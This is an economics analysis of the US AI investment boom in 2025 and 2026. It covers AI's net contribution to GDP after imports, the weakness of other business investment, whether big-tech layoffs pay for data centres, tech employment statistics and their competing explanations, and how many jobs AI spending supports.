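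S&P Global estimated that American GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5% larger than it would have been if spending on data centres, power, equipment, software and research had kept to its 2011 to 2022 trend. Goldman's latest estimate is much larger, putting AI hardware investment at $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP. The official total for information-processing equipment was only $148 billion higher in 2025 than in 2022, so Goldman's figure must include other categories as well as the rapid growth in 2026.

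### Why imported servers add little to GDP

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Economists subtract imports because the other categories include goods made abroad. Suppose an American company spends $4.5 million to install a rack of AI servers, including $3 million for the rack itself, roughly the proportions that Carpinelli and colleagues give. If the rack comes from Mexico, investment rises by $4.5 million and imports by $3 million, so American GDP rises by only $1.5 million. The other $3 million supports output and jobs in other countries.

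American companies design most AI chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of them, and much server assembly also happens abroad. Monthly US imports of technology products tripled in two years to $60 billion, according to the ING economist James Knightley in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026). Imports may stay high for as long as the boom lasts. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, note that each generation of equipment is much better than the last, but companies must keep buying to get the benefit.

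Estimates of AI's contribution to growth depend heavily on whether they subtract imports. In a widely quoted calculation reported by Fortune (2025), the Harvard economist Jason Furman found that without information-processing equipment and software, the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first half of 2025. He did not subtract imports. Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, did, and found that technology investment provided about 20% of growth in the first nine months of that year. Subtracting imports lowered its estimated first-quarter contribution from more than one percentage point to almost 0.3.

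More recent estimates are closer to a third. Soto and colleagues estimate that AI-related spending contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Knightley estimates that its share of growth in the year to the second quarter was 44% before subtracting imports and 36% afterwards. The higher share in 2026 may reflect faster investment, but early 2025 was also unusual because companies were rushing to import goods before new tariffs took effect.

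Imports continued to offset much of the boom later in 2026. They took 1.5 percentage points off second-quarter growth in the first official estimate, according to Business Report's *US GDP growth slows to 1.5% in second quarter*. For the third quarter, the economist James Hamilton wrote in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that AI investment made a big contribution to growth, but a more modest one after subtracting imports. The government has since raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision partly to stronger AI and software investment.

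Subtracting imports could also understate GDP. The price of an imported server includes the profit that Nvidia, an American company, makes on the chips inside. National accounts should record this income as an American export, and GDP is too low if they miss some of it. Goldman economists estimated that AI had raised true American output by about $160 billion since 2022, according to another article in Fortune (2025). They argued that official figures missed most of this, partly because they count chips as components rather than final products. If Goldman is right, AI has raised American profits more than official growth figures show. That would not by itself mean more American jobs, since the factories are still abroad.

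### Business investment outside AI

Knightley found that investment in everything other than computers and software was lower than a year earlier in every quarter from the end of 2024 to the first quarter of 2026. In that last quarter, according to CEPR, investment in industrial equipment was almost unchanged from the previous summer, investment in transport equipment was 11.5% below its level in the second quarter of 2025, and factory construction was almost 25% below its late 2024 peak.

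Investment outside AI showed little sign of a strong recovery by the third quarter of 2026. Baker reports that construction other than data centres had been falling since the start of 2025 and that inflation-adjusted spending on other equipment had barely risen in two years. Business investment as a whole grew at an annual rate of 12.7% that quarter, according to the first estimate, so AI more than made up for the weakness elsewhere.

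Kalyani and Li reached a similar result by sorting companies instead of types of spending. They counted positive and negative words in sentences about AI from listed companies' calls with investors, and labelled the most enthusiastic companies "AI-positive". Since the start of 2024, these companies have accounted for all the growth in listed companies' capital spending, while spending by the others has fallen slightly. Most of the increase came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The method counts all of an AI-positive company's capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses, and companies that spend heavily on AI have a reason to praise it. The results are therefore good evidence of which companies are investing, but weaker evidence that optimism about AI is the cause.

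AI spending could be reducing other investment in several ways. Baker thinks the most important is competition for real resources. Data-centre builders hire construction workers whom other projects need, and they push up the price of chips that other companies also buy. AI spending may also raise borrowing costs. The interest rate on ten-year government bonds rose by about one percentage point in the year to October 2026, and many economists blame AI spending for most of the rise. Baker is less sure, because investors may simply expect the Federal Reserve to keep its rates higher.

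Some of the decline has causes other than AI. Factory construction boomed after the CHIPS Act subsidised semiconductor plants, and Knightley attributes the later fall in technology construction outside data centres to the end of that programme. High mortgage rates have hurt housing, which isn't part of business investment. AI probably explains more of the weakness in 2026, when builders reported worker shortages and chip prices were rising, than in late 2024.

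### Are job cuts paying for data centres?

By late July 2026, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft had cut nearly 50,000 jobs that year, about 6% of their corporate staff, according to a Financial Times analysis reported in PYMNTS's *Tech Titans Slash 140K Jobs as AI Spending Soars* (2026). Digi.no gives the figure as 6% of all their staff, but that can't be right. The four companies had about two million employees, most of them in Amazon's warehouses and delivery network, so 50,000 would be about 2.4%. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, argued in April that even where AI isn't replacing workers, the money that used to pay them is going to AI.

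The table compares 2021 with 2025, using figures from the companies' annual reports. Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after paying its staff and suppliers but before buying equipment. Dollar amounts are in billions. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Oracle's in May.

| Company | Capex, 2021 | Capex, 2025 | Operating cash flow, 2021 | Operating cash flow, 2025 | Employees, 2021 | Employees, 2025 |
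|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 61 | 131 | 46 | 140 | 1,608,000 | 1,576,000 |
| Microsoft | 21 | 65 | 77 | 136 | 181,000 | 228,000 |
| Meta | 19 | 70 | 58 | 116 | 72,000 | 79,000 |
| Oracle | 2 | 21 | 16 | 21 | 132,000 | 162,000 |

Until 2025, most of these companies could pay for more capex without cutting staff. Operating cash flow rose by more than capex did at Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Microsoft, Meta and Oracle employed more people in 2025 than in 2021, though Oracle's increase came mostly from buying the health-records company Cerner in 2022. Oracle's cash flow was the exception, as its capex slightly exceeded its operating cash flow in 2025.

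The 2026 plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are much harder to afford. Their combined operating cash flow was about $555 billion in 2025 and would have to grow by 30% in one year to cover the planned capex of $725 billion. Otherwise they would have to borrow, draw down their cash, return less money to shareholders or cut other costs.

Job cuts can cover only a small part of AI spending. If each of the 50,000 jobs cost $300,000 a year in pay and benefits, the cuts would save $15 billion a year. The companies making the cuts, together with Alphabet, expected to spend well over $800 billion on AI in 2026, so the savings would equal less than 2% of that spending. Severance pay would reduce the savings in the first year.

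The savings matter more for reported profits. A company that buys servers spreads their cost over several years in its accounts, often six. At that rate, saving $15 billion on pay would offset a year's accounting cost for $90 billion of servers. An executive who wants to keep AI spending from reducing profit margins therefore has a reason to cut staff, even though the cuts barely help to pay for the servers. This is the most plausible version of the claim that job cuts pay for data centres.

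Capex may also pay for itself. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate from published rental prices that a rack of AI servers in constant use earns back its cost in about a year. Companies that typically earned returns this fast would have little need to save on payroll, but payback can take longer because large customers negotiate discounts and a rack earns nothing until its building has power.

Executives have given different reasons for their job cuts. When Meta cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he had wrongly expected the pandemic surge in online activity to last. Microsoft's Satya Nadella came closest to describing a trade-off. In January 2023 he announced 10,000 job cuts and said the company would move money and people towards areas with long-term growth. Microsoft expanded its investment in OpenAI the same month. Amazon's Andy Jassy told staff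 in June 2025 that AI would shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. But after Amazon cut 14,000 jobs that October, he told investors that the reason was the company's culture, not its finances or AI.

These statements all came before the 2026 cuts. Executives also choose their explanations with an audience in mind. Enrico Moretti, an economist at Berkeley, says technology executives tend to credit AI with making them efficient "rather than admit that they overhired". Challenger's firm notes that blaming AI can please investors but put off current and future employees.

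### Over-hiring and productivity

Over-hiring is a strong explanation for the earlier layoffs. Microsoft grew from 144,000 employees in 2019 to 221,000 in 2022, and Meta from 45,000 to 86,000. But Meta then cut its workforce to 67,000 by the end of 2023 and expanded it to 79,000 by the end of 2025, so over-hiring in 2021 can't easily explain why it cut jobs again in 2026. Microsoft's workforce hardly changed between 2022 and 2025, so some of its later cuts could still be a delayed correction.

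AI may also let companies do the same work with fewer people. When the payments company Block made mass layoffs in 2026, Jack Dorsey, who runs it, said AI was changing how many people the company needed. Block is not a big builder of data centres, so its cuts are unlikely to be paying for any. They could still be a correction for over-hiring.

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger group, 1,784 listed American companies. It measures how closely each company's share price moved with weekly use of AI, and separately with use of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using other software. For each standard deviation of exposure to AI in general, companies increased their capital spending about 9% faster, but they did not clearly advertise fewer jobs. Companies more exposed to agents advertised fewer jobs but did not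 invest more.

If companies were generally cutting hiring to pay for capex, the companies that raised capex should also have cut hiring. The result fits better with agents doing some of the work. It doesn't rule out a trade-off at the hyperscalers, because a handful of very large companies have little influence on an average across 1,784 companies. The result is also based on job advertisements, and a company can lay people off while still advertising jobs.

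Evidence from the hyperscalers is mixed. Alphabet's operating cash flow in 2025 was about $165 billion, well above its $91 billion of capex, and the Financial Times did not name it among the companies behind the 50,000 cuts. Amazon and Oracle had almost no cash left after capex and both made large cuts, which fits the claim. But Microsoft also cut jobs, even though it had $70 billion left after capex.

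## Employment statistics: payrolls, layoffs and job advertisements

The hyperscalers employ only a small part of the technology workforce, so the effect of AI investment on jobs depends mostly on what other employers do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates employment across all employers by asking about 119,000 businesses and government agencies each month how many people are on their payrolls. Once a year it corrects the results against nearly complete tax records.

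The information sector had about 2.7 million jobs in 2010 and about 2.9 million just before the pandemic. It then grew quickly to a peak of about 3.12 million in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. By November 2026 it was down to 2.74 million, about as many as in 2015, according to Wolf Street. That is a loss of roughly 385,000 jobs, or 12%.

The losses came in two waves. The table shows jobs in thousands, using the bureau's October 2026 figures and its earlier series *All Employees, Information*.

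| Period | Jobs at start | Jobs at end | Average change per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to September 2024 | 3,120 | 2,903 | −10 |
| September 2024 to October 2025 | 2,903 | 2,853 | −4 |
| October 2025 to October 2026 | 2,853 | 2,734 | −10 |

The second wave may be easing. The sector lost 21,000 jobs in August 2026 but only 1,000 in October, and it gained 1,000 in November.

### What the information sector leaves out, and what it includes

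The information sector is a poor match for what most people mean by technology. It includes phone companies and film studios but excludes computer systems design, the large industry that writes custom software and runs other companies' IT. The table shows Bureau of Labor Statistics job counts by industry, in thousands.

| Industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 594.1 | 559.1 | −35.0 | −5.9% |
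| Computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting | 480.7 | 454.8 | −25.9 | −5.4% |
| Publishing, including software | 903.5 | 880.0 | −23.5 | −2.6% |
| Film and sound recording | 348.0 | 328.4 | −19.6 | −5.6% |
| Broadcasting, streaming and social networks | 342.8 | 327.6 | −15.2 | −4.4% |
| Search portals, libraries and archives | 183.7 | 184.3 | +0.6 | +0.3% |
| Computer systems design (outside the sector) | 2,379.7 | 2,354.1 | −25.6 | −1.1% |

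Phone companies and film studios account for 46% of the information jobs lost in that year. Few of those jobs depended on venture capital, and telecommunications has been shrinking for decades. Computer systems design, which employs almost as many people as the whole information sector, lost a far smaller share of its jobs.

Cloud data centres belong to the computing infrastructure industry, which lost 5.4% of its jobs during a year of record spending on data centres. The industry also includes companies that process other firms' data, so data centres may have added staff while the rest of the industry shrank. But if AI investment is creating many jobs, most of them must be outside this industry.

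Software publishing, the industry that sells finished software products, has held up much better than the sector as a whole. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours Worked for Information* gives an index of total hours worked at software publishers, with 2017 set to 100. The index rose from 141.5 in 2021 to a peak of 169.2 in 2023 and was still 167.6 in 2025, 1% below the peak and 18% above 2021. Software publishers mostly stopped growing, which is bad for people looking for a first job but much milder than a 12% cut.

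Computer systems design falls in between. Its employment peaked at 2,533,800 jobs, according to *All Employees* on GuruFocus, a data site that republishes the bureau's series. By November 2025 employment had fallen 5% from that record, and it has fallen about another 1% since.

Revisions make small changes in these figures hard to trust. The bureau first estimated June 2025 employment in computer systems design at about 2,431,000 jobs, then lowered the figure to 2,399,900 after checking it against tax records. That correction of 31,000 is larger than the industry's loss in the year to October 2026.

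### Technology companies or technology jobs

Technology employment can be counted by industry, which includes everyone at a technology company, such as a software firm's accountants, or by occupation, which includes everyone who does technical work, such as a programmer at a bank. CompTIA, a trade association for the IT industry, estimated that about 5.3 million Americans worked at technology companies in late 2025 and about 6.6 million had technology occupations, according to Computerworld's *Tech sector continues downward slide amid modest US job growth in November*.

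The two counts can give very different results for the same month. CompTIA estimated that technology companies lost 6,878 jobs in November 2025, while technology occupations lost about 134,000.

The smaller number is more reliable. The occupation count comes from the government's monthly survey of about 60,000 households, and only about one worker in 25 has a technology job, so the sample contains perhaps two or three thousand technology workers. A fall of 134,000, or 2%, could come from about 50 people in the sample. The bureau says that a monthly change in total employment has to reach about 650,000 in the household survey to be statistically significant, compared with about 122,000 in the payroll survey. There was also no household survey in October 2025 because of the government shutdown, so the November change covers two months.

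The unemployment rate for technology workers comes from the same household survey, but its rise since 2022 is large enough to be real. CompTIA put the rate at 1.5% in January 2023, when the national rate was 3.4%. By November 2025 it was 4%, against 4.6% nationally, according to CIO Dive. Technology workers were still less likely to be unemployed than the average worker, but the gap had narrowed by more than half. The national rate has since fallen to 4%, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

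The industry counts are also imperfect because some information workers have moved to workplaces that the bureau counts under another industry. If these moves explained much of the decline in information jobs, similar industries should have grown. Between October 2025 and October 2026, scientific research services added 18,000 jobs and management and technical consulting added 46,000, but computer systems design, the most natural destination for a programmer, shrank. Reclassification may therefore explain part of the decline, but the figures don't show how much.

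Industries that build and equip data centres did grow. Contractors who do electrical work, plumbing and similar trades on non-residential buildings added 101,000 jobs over the same year. Makers of computers and electronics added 18,000, and makers of electrical equipment 19,000. The total of about 137,000 is close to the 144,000 jobs lost in information and computer systems design. Wolf Street attributes the growth in construction employment to factory building as well as the AI boom, so some of the new jobs are unrelated to AI. AI investment may have offset part of the year's losses numerically, but unemployed programmers can't easily become electricians.

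### Announced layoffs

The table shows Challenger, Gray & Christmas's totals of announced job cuts at technology companies and of cuts in all industries that employers attributed to AI. The firm has tracked the AI-attributed cuts since 2023.

| Year | Cuts at technology companies | Cuts blamed on AI, all industries |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 13,000 | |
| 2022 | 97,000 | |
| 2023 | 168,000 | 4,200 |
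| 2024 | 134,000 | 12,700 |
| 2025 | 154,000 | 54,800 |
| 2026, January to November | 178,450 | 142,393 |

In 2023, when employers hardly ever blamed AI for layoffs, technology companies announced almost as many job cuts as in 2026, so a large wave of technology layoffs can happen without AI. Technology accounted for 26% of all job cuts announced in the first 11 months of 2026, according to Blumenfeld.

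Employers blamed AI for 21% of all job cuts in those months, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The monthly figures varied widely. AI accounted for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 (40% of that month's total), 1,265 in October (3%) and 20,992 in November (28%).

Those swings are the best reason to distrust the stated causes. The number of cuts attributed to AI fell about 30-fold between May and October, which changes in AI's ability to replace workers can't explain. The monthly figure depends on whether a few big companies make announcements. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier.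 Procter & Gamble's plan therefore probably accounts for most of November's AI total.

Andy Challenger said that consumer-goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI in November, and were tying it to long-term plans, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). A plan that names the work a machine will do is better evidence than a press release that mentions AI in passing, but it is still evidence of what managers expect, and they may be wrong.

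The reasons employers give for layoffs also depend on who is asking. New York State added a question about automation to its compulsory layoff notices in March 2025. In the first months no employer answered yes, while companies were telling investors that AI made them more efficient. Companies might have been exaggerating to investors or hiding the truth from the state.

Layoff announcements also leave out most of what happens in the labour market. American employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in a typical month, so the cuts blamed on AI in 2026 amount to less than 1% of the total. The announcements also exclude jobs that companies use AI to avoid refilling when people leave. If AI mainly reduces hiring, as seems likely at companies that want to avoid the cost and bad publicity of layoffs, the announcements could badly understate its effect.

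### Job advertisements

Job advertisements respond faster than payrolls, because a company can stop advertising long before it cuts anyone. The job site Indeed publishes an index of American software-development advertisements, set to 100 in February 2020. The index more than doubled by early 2022, then fell to about 65 by early 2025, meaning employers were advertising roughly a third fewer software jobs than before the pandemic.

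Software job advertisements had been falling for more than six months when ChatGPT came out, so generative AI can't have started the slump. But the fall continued through 2023 and 2024, and AI could have prolonged it.

The software job market showed signs of recovery in early 2026, when Indeed had about a tenth more software job advertisements than a year earlier. But payrolls in computer systems design kept falling, from 2,369,600 in March to 2,354,100 in October. Either the extra advertisements led to few hires, or companies were replacing people who left. Companies can also leave advertisements online at little cost, and one advertisement can represent no job or twenty.

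The share of job advertisements on Indeed that mention AI has grown, and by the end of 2025 it was about 4% across all occupations and nearly 45% in data and analytics. This is weak evidence that AI is creating jobs, because the share also rises when, for example, a bank adds "experience with AI tools" to an advertisement for an analyst it would have hired anyway.

### Interest rates

The timing of interest rate increases fits the beginning of the slump well. Software job advertisements peaked at about the time the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and employment in the information sector peaked eight months later.

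Interest rates explain the later job losses less well. The Fed began cutting in September 2024 and had lowered its main rate by 1.75 percentage points by the end of 2025. Job losses in the information sector slowed after the first cuts, from about 10,000 a month to 4,000, but returned to 10,000 a month after rates had fallen further. This evidence isn't conclusive, because lower rates can take a year or more to affect hiring and long-term borrowing costs rose again in 2026.

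Housing is a useful comparison for the effect of interest rates because home buyers and builders depend heavily on borrowing. Employment in residential construction fell by 1.2% between October 2025 and October 2026. If high rates were the main cause of the technology job losses, housing should have lost at least as large a share of its jobs. Information employment fell by 4.2%, so something else must have contributed there. Employment in computer systems design fell by only 1.1%, about the same as in residential construction, so high rates could still explain that decline.

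### Over-hiring in 2020 and 2021

Over-hiring during the pandemic can explain the information sector's job losses up to autumn 2024, but it can't easily explain the losses since. If over-hiring were the only cause, employment should have stopped falling at roughly the level it would otherwise have reached. The sector was back to its pre-pandemic size of about 2.9 million jobs in autumn 2024, and it has lost nearly 170,000 more since.

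Computer systems design still has more jobs than the roughly 2.2 million it had in early 2020, so some companies may still be reversing earlier over-hiring. But the industry grew by more than 4% a year in the 2010s. Had it grown by even 3% a year since, it would have almost 2.7 million jobs, roughly 300,000 more than it does. Reversing over-hiring alone would not push employment that far below its earlier path. However, interest rates were very low in the 2010s, so that growth rate may never have been sustainable.

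### The tax rule on research costs

A 2022 change to Section 174 of the tax code made companies spread the deduction for software developers' pay over five years, or fifteen for developers abroad.

The effect on a small company could be severe. Suppose a firm earns $1 million and spends all of it on American developers. It has made no profit, but under the rule it can deduct only $100,000 in the first year, because the five years start halfway through the first. It then owes 21% tax on the other $900,000, or $189,000, and has no money left to pay it. In the second year it can deduct $300,000 and owes $147,000. The tax bill shrinks each year as deductions from earlier years add up, and disappears in the sixth year if the payroll stays the same.

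The rule is therefore a plausible reason for small, profitable software firms to hire less. It matters much less for startups with large losses, since many of them owe no tax even with the smaller deduction. Large companies could pay the extra tax from cash on hand.

Congress restored the immediate deduction for American developers in July 2025, backdated to the start of that year. Employment in computer systems design still fell from 2,395,700 in July 2025 to 2,354,100 in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Computer Systems Design and Related Services*. If losing the deduction had been the main cause of the slump, hiring should have recovered.

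Software job advertisements on Indeed also boomed until 2022 and then slumped in Britain, Canada, Germany and France, where companies don't pay American tax on their local developers. Those countries shared the rise in interest rates, the pandemic hiring boom and access to the same AI tools. The tax rule probably made the American slump somewhat worse without being its main cause.

### Offshoring

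American companies may have moved the work to cheaper countries instead of eliminating it. India is the best place to check, because it has the largest industry serving foreign technology customers.

India's outsourcing companies did not gain as they would have if this explanation were right. Three of the largest, Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys and Wipro, together lost about 64,000 employees in the year to March 2024, when American technology employers were also cutting jobs. Weak demand from clients seems to have hurt workers in both countries.

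But foreign companies also run their own offices in India, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2024, several hundred thousand more than in 2019, according to the Indian industry association Nasscom. Many of those people work for European companies, or in finance and customer service. Even so, the increase is large compared with the roughly 150,000 jobs that American computer systems design has lost since its peak. Offshoring could explain a meaningful part of the American decline, but payroll statistics can't show whether it does because they count only jobs in the US.

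The tax rule should have discouraged offshoring, since it still requires companies to spread the cost of foreign developers over fifteen years. The Indian offices grew anyway, which suggests that the savings on pay are large.

### AI

AI cannot explain why the slump started, because job advertisements were already falling before ChatGPT was released. It is a more plausible cause of the second wave of job losses in the information sector, which began in late 2025. By then companies had reversed their pandemic hiring, interest rates were falling and Congress had restored the tax deduction. AI agents were also far better at programming than the chatbots of 2023. This argument depends on ruling out other causes, so it could be wrong if it misses one, and offshoring has not been ruled out.

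Another test is whether other industries that do a lot of language-based office work, which current AI handles well, also lost jobs. The table uses the bureau's figures, in thousands. Total private employment rose by 0.7% over the same period.

| Industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business support services, including call centres | 643.4 | 622.1 | −3.3% |
| Insurance | 3,007.5 | 2,917.8 | −3.0% |
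| Advertising and public relations | 481.1 | 478.2 | −0.6% |
| Accounting and payroll services | 1,126.4 | 1,125.9 | 0.0% |
| Legal services | 1,228.4 | 1,251.2 | +1.9% |
| Management and technical consulting | 1,860.0 | 1,905.7 | +2.5% |
| Specialised design | 147.3 | 151.3 | +2.7% |

Call centres and insurers lost jobs about as quickly as software and other publishers, as one would expect if AI were replacing routine office work. But law firms, consultants and designers added jobs faster than the rest of the economy, although AI can do many of their tasks too. One possible reason is that AI has made their services cheaper or better, so clients buy more. Another is that these firms keep their experienced staff and hire fewer beginners. That change would not show up in industry totals, but studies of young workers in exposed jobs can detect it.

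Telecommunications and film lost jobs faster than the rest of the information sector, but AI is not an obvious cause. Phone companies have been cutting staff since long before language models existed. The 385,000 jobs lost across the sector should therefore not all be attributed to AI. The losses that most plausibly involve AI are those in software, data processing and computer systems design since October 2025. They total about 75,000 at most, and other causes account for some of them.

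## Estimates of how many jobs AI money pays for

Payroll statistics count jobs without identifying who paid for them. To estimate how many jobs AI investment supports, one has to follow the money from the companies that raise it to their staff and suppliers. For a company's own staff, the calculation is:

job-years = money spent × share spent on staff ÷ yearly cost per worker

The yearly cost of a worker includes salary, benefits, payroll taxes and any shares the company gives them.

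### A billion dollars in two kinds of company

The table applies the formula to $1 billion spent by software startups in 2021 and $1 billion spent by a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable models.

| | Software startups, 2021 | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | $1bn | $1bn |
| Share spent on staff | 70% (illustrative) | 20% (illustrative, based on two developers) |
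| Yearly cost per worker | $200,000 (illustrative) | $3m (OpenAI's London staff) |
| Job-years on their own payrolls | 3,500 | 67 |

The startup column reuses the invented example of 100 ordinary startups in a good year. The staff share in the other column comes from MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. According to Epoch AI, staff made up 15% of MiniMax's costs in the first nine months of 2025 and 23% of Z.ai's in the first half of that year. Computing made up about 60% of costs at both.

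The cost per worker comes from OpenAI's British subsidiary, which spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Most of this was in shares. BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, a summary of a Guardian report, puts shares at £168 million and salaries at £87 million.

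Combining Chinese cost shares with London pay is crude, but Anthropic's accounts lead to a similar estimate. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. The research firm Sacra's profile, *Anthropic*, reports revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.3 billion for the first nine months of the year, so its costs were about $34.5 billion. Even if all 5,300 people had worked there since January, that would be 3,975 job-years, or 115 per $1 billion of costs. Leaving out share awards and donations, which use little cash, raises the figure to about 135.

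A frontier developer therefore supports perhaps 65 to 135 job-years on its own payroll per $1 billion, compared with 3,500 at the software startups. The high cost of computing is only part of the reason. In the table, the developer spends 20% of its money on staff, compared with 70% at the startups, but each of its workers also costs 15 times as much. If its staff cost $200,000 a year each, the same 20% would pay for 1,000 job-years.

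OpenAI's accounts do not separate pay from computing. Its costs rose from about $12.4 billion in 2024 to $34 billion in 2025, according to audited documents described in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. About $19 billion went on research and development and nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Both categories can include salaries and payments to suppliers. But close to half of the total went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so staff must have received well under half. At the software startups' rate, $34 billion would have paid for 119,000 job-years, while OpenAI employed a few thousand people.

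### Money raised but not yet spent

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. The company has raised about $27 million per employee and spent less than $2 million of that. Customers' payments now cover most of its costs.

Venture totals for 2026 are a poor guide to employment that year. Anthropic raised $95 billion in two rounds in February and May, more than a fifth of the venture money raised by American AI companies in the first nine months of the year. Most of the $95 billion has not yet paid for any jobs, except those that Anthropic's banks and borrowers may have funded with it.

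When Anthropic spends the money, most of it will probably go on computing. Sacra reports that the company has signed purchase and lease commitments of about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Computing cost Anthropic $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $25 billion a year. To keep the same ratio of payroll to computing costs, Anthropic would have to almost triple its payroll within a year. It also can't easily cut its computing commitments, because about 70% of the contracts in its original filing could not be cancelled, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

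OpenAI raised $110 billion in February 2026, including $80 billion from Amazon and Nvidia, which also sell computing to OpenAI, according to its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). That sum is hard to compare with OpenAI's workforce because the company does not regularly publish a headcount. Epoch AI estimates current staff at OpenAI and Anthropic by assuming that both companies kept growing at the rate of the previous six months.

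AI developers can also grow quickly without hiring in proportion. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of the same months in 2025. It now earns $6.6 million a year per employee, close to Nvidia's $7.2 million, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*.

### Smaller startup teams

Small AI startups pay for far more jobs per dollar than the big developers do, though their teams have shrunk too. The best figures come from Carta, whose software tracks who owns shares in startups. The table shows the average number of employees at startups raising each type of round. The seed and Series A figures are from Sierra Ventures' *Inception Investing in 2026 According to Data*, and the others are from Carta's *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025*.

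| Round | Earlier average | Latest average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 10.3 (2021) | 6.2 | −40% |
| Series A | 25.9 (peak) | 16.8 | −35% |
| Series B | 53 (2023) | 45 (2025) | −15% |
| Series D | about 185 (2023) | 131 (2025) | −29% |

These averages combine AI companies with the rest. Carta argues that AI is now part of every sector, which makes the two groups hard to separate. AI startups have fewer employees per dollar raised, but the blog post *Do AI-enabled companies need fewer people?* questions whether this means they need fewer employees. A company that raises twice as much money with the same team has half as many employees per dollar raised.

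Walker (2025) explains in *Is AI Actually Taking Startup Jobs Data From 2019 to 2024* that Carta counts only full-time employees who hold shares in the company on the day the round closes. A startup that replaced employees with contractors would therefore seem to shrink. Other sources give very different team sizes. The blog post puts the median Series A company at 47 employees, which is almost three times Carta's average and down from 57 in 2020. Both sources show teams shrinking, but the exact team size is uncertain.

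At about $4 million a round, $1 billion of seed money would fund 250 startups, with about 1,550 employees at Carta's latest average team size. If the money lasts 18 to 24 months and these smaller teams don't grow or shrink, it would support between 2,300 and 3,100 job-years, not far below the 3,500 in the 2021 example. But seed rounds receive little of the AI money because megadeals take most of it.

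Hiring has fallen along with team size. Startups on Carta hired about 74,000 people a month in early 2022 and about 32,000 a month by the middle of 2025, while funding rose. Sierra Ventures says hiring and funding used to move together. In January 2026, startups hired 26,030 people, the fewest for any January since 2018, and 20,378 left. That is 1.3 hires for each departure, compared with 3.8 in January 2022. Startups often report hires late, so the latest figures may rise.

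Carta links the change to the launch of ChatGPT, but the timing is weaker evidence than Carta suggests. Net hiring peaked in January 2022, ten months before the launch and shortly before interest rates began to rise. Startups were also hiring unusually fast in 2021, when, in Carta's words, "headcount was the strategy" at many companies. Part of the fall came because investors no longer wanted to pay for that much hiring. Walker considers AI a likely contributor, but he also points to pressure on startups to be more efficient.

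More recent evidence fits better with the idea that AI is changing what startups buy. Walker (2026), in *State of Startup Compensation Highlights From 1M Employees*, reports that spending on AI models is replacing payroll costs. If startups moved a tenth of their total budget from pay to AI services, every $1 billion they spent would support 500 fewer job-years at $200,000 each. Pay has risen fastest for the people who build AI. Between January 2024 and February 2026, the median salary of AI engineers at startups rose by 9.1% and the median value of their initial share grants by 31%, compared with 6.4% and 11% across all roles over about two years.

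### The jobs that computing pays for

Anthropic spends more on computing than on everything else combined, but very little of that money goes toward its own buildings and machines. Its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was $482 million. It rents computing from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Fried reports that its payments to SpaceX alone could reach $3.1 billion a month. Any jobs this money supports are mostly at cloud companies, chip makers, builders and power companies.

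Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of the cost of a data centre, according to Tully. For a new $1 billion data centre, a cloud company would spend about $800 million on equipment and $200 million on the building and its power and cooling systems.

The equipment supports few jobs in the US. At Nvidia's revenue of $7.2 million per employee, $800 million of orders would correspond to about 110 job-years there. The factories that make the chips and assemble the servers employ many more people, but mostly abroad.

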